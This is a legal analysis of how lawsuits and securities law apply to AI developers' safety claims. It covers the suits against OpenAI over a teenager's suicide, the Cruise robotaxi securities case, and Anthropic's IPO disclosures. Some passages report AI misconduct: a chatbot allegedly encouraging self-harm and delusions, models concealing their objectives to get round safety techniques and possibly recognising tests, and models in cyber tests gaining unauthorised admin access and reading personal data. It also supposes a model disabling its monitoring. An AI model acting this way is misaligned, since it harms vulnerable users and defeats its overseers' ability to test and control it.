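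On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. All eight cases appear to be at an early stage.

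### When someone gets hurt relying on a safety claim

A false assurance can lead someone to take a physical risk. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, then slipped on a vinyl floor. She said the magazine had not tested the shoes properly. A California appeal court allowed her to sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes. A developer that advertises safety tests it has not carried out would be in a similar position.

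An injured person can sometimes sue over a statement that someone else relied on. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had written glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. A student said he assaulted her at his next school. The California Supreme Court let her sue the former employers because the school that hired him had allegedly relied on their references. A child could make a similar claim if a parent had let them use ChatGPT after reading that it "helps keep teens safe".

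The Raines do not bring a separate misrepresentation claim. In their UCL claim, they refer to parents in general who would rely on OpenAI's assurances. Since few users read safety frameworks, a misrepresentation claim is more promising when it is based on marketing, such as a page about teenage safety that a parent may well have read.

### A company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, nobody needs to have read the policy, because it serves only as evidence of reasonable care. The leading California case is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), in which a police car on an emergency call struck another car and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's rules on emergency driving because they were evidence of how much care the officer should have taken, though breaking them was not automatically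 negligent.

In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section. The trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's manual tended to show what the company recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial because the test was what a reasonable company would have done, and a business may set itself stricter rules than the law requires.

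Some judges have gone further and kept such rules from the jury. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's supreme court excluded a streetcar company's rules. It reasoned that admitting them would punish the most careful companies, since a company with no rules would give its opponents nothing to quote. The same could happen with AI. If plaintiffs routinely use the ambitious statements in safety frameworks as evidence, developers' lawyers will remove them.

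But a company's rules often show what it knew about a danger and what precautions it thought practical. Without them, a jury would find it harder to judge a developer's conduct, because few outsiders know how to test a frontier model. Publishing frameworks also helps developers reassure customers and governments, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them anyway.

The Raines argue that a reasonable company would have kept the earlier refusal rule or built in automatic shutdowns and referrals to real help. OpenAI could answer that abruptly refusing to talk might leave a suicidal person more isolated, and that it changed the rule for that reason. Experts could support either side. The family cites clinicians who recommend that ChatGPT immediately say it is not human and direct the user to a crisis line. This supports a referral, which is different from the flat refusal in the 2022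 rules.

California generally does not let claimants use precautions introduced after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. This protection covers the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, but not the 2022 rule, because OpenAI had that rule before Adam's death and then changed it. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the protection does not apply to strict liability claims, so the Raines may be able to use the parental controls to support theirs.

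### Taking on the job of protecting someone

American law rarely requires people to rescue strangers, but someone who starts to help may have to do it carefully. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law, sets out the conditions in two sections. Section 323 applies when a company undertakes a service that it should recognise as necessary to protect the person receiving it. A company that performs the service carelessly is liable for physical harm to that person if its carelessness increased the risk of harm or the person was harmed because they relied on the service.

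Section 324A covers harm to third parties. An inspector who works for a building's owner, for example, may be liable to a tenant. The tenant has to show that the inspector's carelessness increased the risk, that the inspector had taken over a duty the owner owed to tenants, or that the owner or the tenant relied on the inspection.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists negligent undertaking as a separate claim. Florida comes close to that claim by alleging that OpenAI "assumed voluntarily" its duties of care, but it ties those duties to selling ChatGPT in the state, not to any particular safety promise.

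Courts look closely at what the company undertook to do. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which partly owned the implants' maker, Dow Corning, and had researched silicone's toxicity for it. The California Supreme Court held that this research did not give Dow Chemical a duty to make the implants safe. An AI developer could cite the case to argue that publishing research on dangerous capabilities is not a promise to protect everyone from them.

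Plaintiffs also find it hard to show that a missing safeguard increased the risk. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist was injured at a junction where a developer was supposed to install traffic lights but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. Florida's supreme court was more favorable to the plaintiff's side in *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), after a truck killed a 14-year-old boy walking to his school bus in the dark. The court held that a company that had agreed to maintain the streetlights could owe a duty to pedestrians.

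The Raines could argue that by scanning Adam's messages for self-harm, OpenAI had begun a protective service, not just promised one. But under *Paz*, failing to act on the flags would not by itself have increased the danger. The replies that allegedly encouraged him might have increased it, but the family can sue over those in ordinary negligence without proving an undertaking. Reliance would also be difficult to prove, because his parents would have to show that they knew about the monitoring and watched him less closely as a result.

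Families who have used the parental controls since then may have a better claim. Suppose a mother links her account to her son's and stops checking his phone because OpenAI has told her it will alert her to signs of serious distress. If the system detects a crisis but OpenAI carelessly fails to alert her, she has relied on a specific service meant to protect her child.

A framework for catastrophic risks fits Section 324A poorly. The section requires a service to someone else, and a developer that tests its own model is mostly serving itself. The section would fit better if the developer had agreed to run biological tests for a government agency, and the agency had relied on that agreement and cancelled its own tests.

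### Would following the policy have prevented the harm?

A defendant is liable for a breach only if it contributed to the injury. This is harder to establish in suicide cases because courts have often treated the death as the person's own independent act. California courts have made an exception when the defendant's wrongdoing caused an impulse the person could not control. OpenAI may also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent a young man's suicide. The Raines can reply that they accuse OpenAI of contributing to their son's death, not merely of failing to prevent it.

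A rule on self-harm conversations at least addresses the kind of harm the Raines are suing over. If ChatGPT had followed the rule against enabling self-harm, it would not have given the help the Raines describe. They would still have to persuade a jury that withholding this help would probably have made a difference. OpenAI says Adam had been at risk for years, and it might argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere. The logs should show how he responded to particular replies and whether he tried to get help from other people.

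For the testing claim, the Raines would also have to show that longer tests would have revealed the problem with long conversations, that OpenAI would then have fixed it or delayed the launch, and that the fix would still have worked 11 months later. The lower GPT-4o score helps with the first point because it suggests that a suitable test could have found the weakness.

The rest of the Preparedness Framework has an even weaker link to a suicidal teenager's death. Following its rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons would not have changed what ChatGPT wrote to him. Courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless, so failing to test a model for weapons risks would not make OpenAI liable for an unrelated death.

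Suppose a developer promised to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, released one anyway, and someone used it in an attack. The promise was meant to prevent exactly that harm. The developer could not easily argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, because under Section 449 of the Restatement a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent precisely because it made that crime likely. But the victims would have to prove that the attacker needed the model's help and that the promised safeguards would have blocked that help. If a rival's freely downloadable model gave equally good instructions, the developer would argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

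### Bystanders and users

A user's relatives can often cite the user's chat history, and perhaps statements the family read before subscribing. A bystander may never have used ChatGPT, which would rule out most claims based on the bystander's own reliance, but negligence and product liability claims do not require reliance. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to people in another car hit by a defective vehicle, noting that bystanders have no chance to inspect a product before it injures them.

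Bystanders can have difficulty suing because another person usually caused the harm directly. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's attempt to have the federal case thrown out because of the state case. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused her death by encouraging harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his by encouraging self-harm. The ruling allowed both cases to continue but did not decide either question.

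A victim can blame the product itself if ChatGPT's replies allegedly encouraged the violence. A claim that OpenAI should have noticed a threat and warned someone is harder to win. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens, but it based that duty on their special relationship with the patient. OpenAI would deny having such a relationship with its hundreds of millions of users. A published promise to report credible threats would help a victim argue that the company had accepted some responsibility, but the victim would still have to meet the legal conditions for an undertaking.

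Bystanders can sometimes obtain protection before they are hurt. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her won a temporary order in April requiring OpenAI to keep his account suspended. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so it had to do little to comply.

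### What terms of service can exclude

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous year. If that cap applied to the Raines, they would recover almost nothing even if they won.

The cap probably does not apply to much of the Raines' case. California's Family Code lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. Manufacturers also cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release covering gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a girl with disabilities drowned at a summer camp. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. The cap is more likely to matter for an adult with an ordinary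 negligence claim. It does not bind bystanders, who never agreed to it, or a state suing under its own consumer law.

The terms may still help OpenAI argue that a user misused ChatGPT. In California, however, a user's own fault normally reduces the damages rather than defeating the claim, and a manufacturer has to allow for misuse it can foresee. OpenAI would struggle to argue that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, because it had been writing and revising rules for them since 2022.

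## Investors misled about safety: the suit over GM's Cruise robotaxis

Shareholders can lose money when the truth about a company's safety comes out, even if its products never hurt them. In December 2023, investors in General Motors (GM) sued over what GM and Cruise, its self-driving taxi business, had said about Cruise's cars. The case, *Shamoon v. General Motors*, is a close comparison for a suit over an AI safety framework because a federal judge in Michigan examined an AI company's safety statements one by one. She decided only which statements could support a claim if the investors' allegations are true, and the investors have not yet had to prove those allegations at trial.

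### The collision and Cruise's account of it

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging and told them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Its leaders knew by the next morning that this was untrue, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed government officials that day. Quinn Emanuel found that the leaders were fixated on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident, and kept giving the press an incomplete account.

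What regulators learned is partly in dispute. The California DMV (2023), which licenses driverless cars in the state, wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but that poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings. It also found that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received the full video the day after the crash. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports and described it only in a third, on November 3.

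California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, it also admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case. The admission goes further than the findings of Quinn Emanuel, which had not found evidence establishing that Cruise meant to mislead regulators.

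### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

The investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. They have to prove:

- a false or misleading statement about something material
- scienter
- a connection with the purchase or sale of shares
- reliance on the statement
- a financial loss
- that the misstatement caused the loss, usually because the share price fell when the truth emerged

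Judge Shalina Kumar's opinion of March 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, dealt mostly with falsity and scienter.

Executives often called the cars "fully driverless". The investors took this to mean the cars needed no human help, but remote workers assisted them 2–4% of the time. Kumar dismissed this part of the claim because GM and Cruise had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the car, and Cruise and the press had both disclosed the remote workers.

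A professional body of automotive engineers sets the standard for "Level 4" cars. Within the conditions it is designed for, a Level 4 car must do all the driving itself and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles until staff retrieved them, and that remote workers sometimes directed them to reverse or make U-turns. If so, the cars did not meet the standard. Cruise and GM replied that stopping in a traffic lane can count as a safe stop, but Kumar said she could not resolve that factual question so early in the case.

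She also dismissed claims based on statements that the cars were safer than human drivers, because the investors had provided no comparable facts about how humans drive. An investor who disputed a developer's statement that its model was the safest on the market would likewise need comparable facts about rival models.

Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) describes the ruling as drawing a sharp distinction between plain English and technical terms. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley, conclude from the ruling that AI companies should prefer plain, nontechnical language in public.

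That advice is riskier than it sounds. Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, told investors that the cars could operate "without a human in the loop", a plain-English claim that Kumar found plausibly false. "Fully driverless" was defensible because the companies had repeatedly explained what they meant by it, and it was true in that sense. An AI developer that says a model is below its "High" risk threshold would have the same protection if the statement is true under its published definition of "High", but investors can use that definition to prove the statement false if it is not.

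### What the executives knew

A 1995 federal law makes scienter hard to allege. Before investors can demand a company's internal documents, their complaint must contain facts that make fraud or recklessness by each defendant at least as likely as an innocent explanation.

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board and received regular updates on its technology. Kumar held that this was not enough, because nothing suggested that Barra had seen the evidence about stalled cars or remote driving. The allegations against Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, and Gil West, Cruise's chief operating officer, were much more specific. Both allegedly received briefings on the most serious safety risks and monthly reports on how often remote workers intervened. According to a former employee, Vogt also got calls about broken-down cars almost every night. Kumar wrote that it would be "naïve"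 to attribute his Level 4 claims to mere optimism. She contrasted the case with a 2024 ruling in favour of Tesla, whose investors had not identified any document in which Elon Musk was told that its software fell short.

| Statement | Plausibly false? | Scienter? | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | No | Not considered | Dismissed |
| No "human in the loop" (Ammann) | Yes | No | Dismissed |
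| "Level 4" (GM's executives and Ammann) | Yes | No | Dismissed |
| "Level 4" (Vogt and West) | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| Safer than a human driver | No | Not considered | Dismissed |
| Ready to earn revenue without more research | Defendants objected too late | Not considered | Continued |
| Statements to the press after the crash (Vogt and Cruise) | Undisputed | Yes | Continued |

Safety frameworks could make scienter easier to allege, because they often require that senior people receive test results. If the OpenAI executive who approves a model's risk rating told investors that the model was below the threshold, the investors would know which document to look for. They would still need a source inside the company, as the GM investors had, to learn what was in the document before they could demand a copy.

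Pao and colleagues point to a new Connecticut law under which officers and directors will receive quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk, much as under SB 53. Investors could cite a summary as evidence that the company's leaders knew about a danger they had publicly played down.

### Using regulators' records against a company

Pao and colleagues are only partly right that Kumar compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found gaps large enough to support both falsity and scienter. She tested the Level 4 claims against the engineers' standard, and the defendants did not dispute that the statements to the press were misleading. The investors did use complaints to the California DMV as part of their evidence that the cars malfunctioned. But California's regulations helped the defendants on the "fully driverless" claim, because they allowed for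 remote human operators.

The record mattered more for scienter. Cruise had told some regulators about the dragging but withheld the full video from others, and Kumar could see no legitimate reason to withhold it. This made it harder for the company to argue that it had kept the story from the press only because it was busy investigating.

The broader warning to AI companies is still sound, since SB 53 requires them to report serious incidents to the state, as New York's RAISE Act soon will. Suppose a developer tells state officials that a model disabled its monitoring, and in the same week its chief executive tells investors that the monitoring works. Investors who obtained the report would have evidence that the statement was false and that people in the company knew it. However, they might not see the report for years, because companies do not have to publish incident reports.

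Differences in scope can also cause problems. Pao and colleagues describe a company whose transparency report covers incident reporting for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that it covers every system customers build on those models. Both statements might be honest attempts to describe the same procedure, but the chief executive's is false.

### Importance, reliance and loss

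A fact is material to investors if a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cruise's technology easily met this standard, since the business was worth about $30 billion in February 2021, more than half of GM's value. Materiality may also be easier to show for an AI developer's investors than for its subscribers, because an investor could care a great deal if a failed biological test would delay the company's main product by six months.

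Only people who bought or sold a security can claim damages, and the statement must be connected with the purchase or sale, though it does not have to mention shares. Cruise argued that its comments on the crash had nothing to do with GM's stock, but Kumar held that they qualified because widely read media had carried them and analysts would have considered them. She cited an earlier ruling that technical information in medical journals qualified if analysts used those journals to study drug companies. A model's system card could qualify for the same reason, even if the developer wrote it for researchers.

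Few investors read system cards, but this matters much less when investors sue over widely traded shares than when a consumer sues for fraud. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors relied on a public misstatement, because an efficient market builds public information into the share price and investors rely on that price. Someone who bought shares in a private company cannot use this presumption and would have to show that they knew of the statement and that it influenced their decision.

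Defendants can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, which is easier when the statement is vague. Investors in Goldman Sachs sued over assurances such as "our clients' interests always come first" after regulators accused the bank of misleading clients about a mortgage investment. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the assurances were. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the investors could not sue as a class, partly because the assurances were much less specific than the news that had lowered the share price.

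Investors also have to link their loss to the truth coming out. GM's shares fell by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% after three sets of disclosures, which included the suspension of Cruise's permits and the recall of its whole fleet. When it announced the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Kumar converted this to between 82 and 820 collisions a day, which is right only if Cruise's software did roughly all the driving in the United States. But she needed only a reasonable inference that the cars often failed to stop safely, and the recall was enough to support it.

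Cruise argued that its press statements could not have caused a loss on October 24 because *Forbes* had reported the dragging on October 6. Kumar disagreed because *Forbes* had reported it as a local politician's allegation, and Cruise had responded that it had already shared all pertinent information with regulators and investigators.

This requirement could be a serious problem for investors who learn from a watchdog that a company broke its safety policy. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, relied on public documents. If a listed company's share price fell after a similar analysis, the company would argue that the market already had the information. A leaked test result would avoid this problem because it would be new information.

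The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce Rule 10b-5 without proving reliance or loss. It could therefore bring a case over a false statement about safety testing even if the share price had not moved.

### The case since March 2025

The March 2025 ruling left GM and its executives facing one claim, over statements that Cruise could run a commercial robotaxi business without further research. GM asked Kumar to reconsider. The investors had conceded at a hearing that they were suing each defendant only over its own statements, and the GM defendants had not made the statements at issue. On February 11, 2026, Kumar agreed that she had made a mistake and dismissed the remaining claims against them. The suit continues against Cruise, so the title of Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's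 law firm, is misleading.

The ruling suggests that owning most of a company does not make a parent liable for everything the company says. GM owned about 79% of Cruise. Amazon and Google have much smaller stakes in Anthropic, so shareholders suing either company would probably need to find a false statement that it had made or repeated.

Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* reports that in May 2026 the investors asked Kumar to let them sue on behalf of everyone who bought GM shares in the relevant period. *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that Cruise objected in September, arguing that the lead investors lack standing. One difficulty for them is that they bought GM's shares, not Cruise's. In *Menora Mivtachim v. Frutarom* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that people who had bought shares in one company could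 not sue a company it later acquired over what the acquired company had said about itself. The decision does not bind a judge in Michigan, and GM already owned Cruise when Cruise made its statements. But if Kumar followed the same reasoning, GM's shareholders might be unable to sue either company over Cruise's statements. Microsoft's shareholders would have the same difficulty if they sued OpenAI.

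### When breaking a policy is securities fraud

The closest cases about broken policies mostly concern codes of conduct. Hewlett-Packard (HP) tightened its ethics rules after a 2006 scandal in which investigators working for it tricked phone companies into handing over directors' and journalists' records. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the company's high standards. He resigned in 2010 after HP concluded he had breached its code by hiding a relationship with a contractor and submitting inaccurate expense reports. HP's share price fell and investors sued.

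In January 2017 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected their claim. The court called ethics codes "inherently aspirational", according to *Ninth Circuit* (2017), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The D&O Diary (2017) reports that the judges also said HP's statements about its code were not "objectively verifiable", and that a different ruling could turn almost any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

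The insurer Cigna won a similar case two years later. It had said in its annual report that it had established policies and procedures to comply with Medicare's rules, and had stressed integrity in its code of ethics. In 2016 the government found serious failings and barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonable investor would not rely on such generic statements as assurances that Cigna was complying. Cigna had also warned investors that the rules were complicated and changing.

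Investors did better against two companies whose safety failures killed people. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, BP told investors about its progress on particular safety reforms. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, and investors sued. They alleged, among other things, that BP had said a new safety management system covered its operations when it did not apply to contractors' rigs, such as Deepwater Horizon. In February 2012 a federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but let some about the reforms continue.

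The coal company Massey Energy had reported accident rates that it said were better than the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Investors sued, alleging that the published rates were false, and government investigators found that the mine's operator had recorded hazards in an internal book but left them out of the official one. In March 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia let the case proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

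The main difference between these cases is that someone could check BP's and Massey's statements against a particular record, such as an accident log or the list of sites where a system was in use. Those statements also described what the company had done or measured, while HP's code mostly described how its staff ought to behave. The statements' tense does not explain the results, because Cigna described policies it already had and still won. A company's effort to restore its reputation after a scandal is not enough either, because HP was doing that too. Cruise's "Level 4" claim is like BP's and Massey's statements, since an engineer could compare the cars' performance with the written standard.

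AI safety frameworks have some features of both groups. In HP's case, the court doubted that the company would sway investors by publishing a code that SEC rules required. A developer could argue the same about a framework it published because of SB 53. But companies' ethics codes are much alike, whereas their frameworks contain different thresholds and safeguards, and those differences can affect when a company can release a product.

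### Two sentences from AI frameworks

OpenAI's statement in its Frontier Governance Framework that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" is specific enough to check against the company's records. But if OpenAI skipped a review that would have changed nothing, the false statement might not be material to investors, because the main consequence might be a penalty under SB 53 that OpenAI could easily afford. Investors would have a much better claim if the review would probably have stopped a major release.

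Anthropic once committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless it kept the risks below acceptable levels. That commitment sounds firmer than OpenAI's sentence and would matter more to investors, but it is vaguer about what would count as a breach, because Anthropic decided which risks were acceptable. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share registration documents, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. Many courts apply the same approach under Rule 10b-5. Investors would therefore need evidence such as an internal memo in which Anthropic's staff called a model's risk unacceptable shortly before the company released it.

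A promise about the future is also better protected than a description of current practice. Under the 1995 law, a listed company is generally not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot show that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The protection does not cover an initial public offering. A suitable warning could therefore protect a developer that wrote "we will pause if a model crosses this threshold", but not one that wrote "no model has crossed this threshold".

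### Silence and half-truths

A company that breaks its policy and says nothing about it may not be liable under Rule 10b-5. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil, much of it a high-sulphur type that a new international shipping rule would soon make far less useful. The company did not discuss the shipping rule with investors, and its share price fell by about 41% in 2018 when it announced that customers were renting less storage. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 about misleading statements, even if another regulation required the company to speak, but that a half-truth can. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

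Suppose a developer's framework requires ten tests, and a model fails one. If the developer releases the model without discussing its testing, investors probably have no claim about the omission. If its system card lists only the nine tests the model passed, under the heading "results of our safety evaluations", the developer has told a half-truth. However, leaving required information out of the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public can itself create liability.

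Investors might argue that a framework on a company's website implies that the company is following it. HP's investors made a similar argument, which failed, according to the law firm Benesch, because HP's promotion of its ethics code "did not reasonably suggest that there would be no violations". The argument would be stronger against a developer that regularly announces that it has complied with its framework. If the developer knew of a serious breach when it made that announcement, investors could challenge the announcement itself instead of relying on the developer's silence about the breach.

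### How common these suits are

Pao and colleagues cite the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, which counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and 129% more than in 2023. That implies about 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. The law firm Skadden (2026) puts the 2025 total for all securities class actions at 207, so roughly one in 13 was AI-related.

Filings slowed during 2025. In October Law360 (2025) reported that investors had filed 12 AI-related cases in the first half of the year, which leaves only about four for the second half. Law360 also reviewed nine rulings on motions to dismiss such cases and found that the cases were no more likely to survive than securities suits in general, though nine rulings are too few to be confident. These figures cover many kinds of AI-related suits, including those over exaggerated accounts of what a product can do. More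 investors could now sue over safety frameworks, because Anthropic now has public shareholders, as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have had for years.

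## Anthropic's share offering: safety statements in a prospectus

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, and trading opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The banks handling it could also buy another 147 million shares, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). They seem to have done so, because finanzen.at's *Anthropic’s CEO Just Warned AI Is Moving Too Fast Again* (2026) puts the total raised at $93.5 billion.

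The offering brought Anthropic's safety statements under the Securities Act of 1933, which is much harsher on companies than Rule 10b-5 because investors who sue do not have to show scienter, and most do not have to show reliance. No investor appears to have sued over Anthropic's offering yet.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company going public files a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26 and amended it in November. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages cover risks.

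Anthropic makes some reassuring statements about safety. For example, it describes strict guardrails and "trusted access programs" meant to block misuse of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic warns investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. People may get round its classifiers and monitoring systems, which may also become outdated or be switched off by accident (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

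Anthropic also admits its tests have limits. In a September draft, it wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the public version, it says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic might discover a dangerous capability only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it.

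Some of the risks had already led to incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 targets in 2025 and succeeded in a few cases.

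Anthropic also told investors that it might not put profit first. In the September draft, it warned that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long run, and lower the value of the shares, according to The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Nor did it promise that the public would benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

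thezvi thinks the registration statement still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. A court would be less interested in the tone than in whether Anthropic misstated or left out a particular fact.

### Liability for honest mistakes

Section 11 of the Securities Act applies if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. It also applies if the company left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled.

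The company is liable even if everyone who worked on the document believed it. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described this liability as virtually absolute. The company receives most of the money and controls the information, so Congress made it bear the cost of mistakes. If an engineer wrongly reports that a safety classifier covers all of a developer's products, and the developer repeats this in its prospectus, the executives' honest belief would be a strong defence under Rule 10b-5 but would not help the company under Section 11.

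Most buyers can sue without having read the registration statement. Congress reasoned that the information in it spreads through the market and affects the price everyone pays. But a buyer who knew the truth cannot sue. Buyers must show that they relied on the registration statement if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least 12 months from the registration statement's effective date.

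Omitting information carries more legal risk in a registration statement than elsewhere. SEC rules require companies to describe known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their finances. Investors alleged that when the investment firm Blackstone went public in 2007, it did not disclose that some of its investments were in trouble. A federal appeals court allowed their claims to proceed in 2011, and Blackstone later settled for $85 million. An AI developer could likewise have to disclose a departure from its safety policy if the departure was likely to make it lose a major customer or delay an important model.

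Everyone who signs the registration statement can also be liable, as can every director and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a separate company. Investors might also sue that company under a provision covering those who control the issuer.

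Unlike the company, directors and underwriters have a due-diligence defence. They must show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what the company wrote. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the underwriters' defence failed because they had accepted the managers' answers without checking them against contracts and minutes. The defence also failed for a director who had joined the board only about a month before the offering.

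Underwriters of an AI developer's shares would be unwise to rely on the chief executive's word that the company follows its safety policy. They could ask for unredacted risk reports, compare them with the test results and interview the staff who recommended each release. If the prospectus quoted an outside evaluator with the evaluator's consent, the evaluator would probably count as an expert. The underwriters could then rely on the quoted passage unless they had reason to doubt it, but the evaluator might be liable for it.

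Section 12(a)(2) covers false or misleading statements made in a prospectus or orally by sellers during a public offering, such as in a presentation to fund managers. Buyers can return their shares and get their money back with interest, or claim damages if they have already sold them. They do not have to prove reliance or scienter, but a seller can escape liability by showing that it could not have discovered the error with reasonable care.

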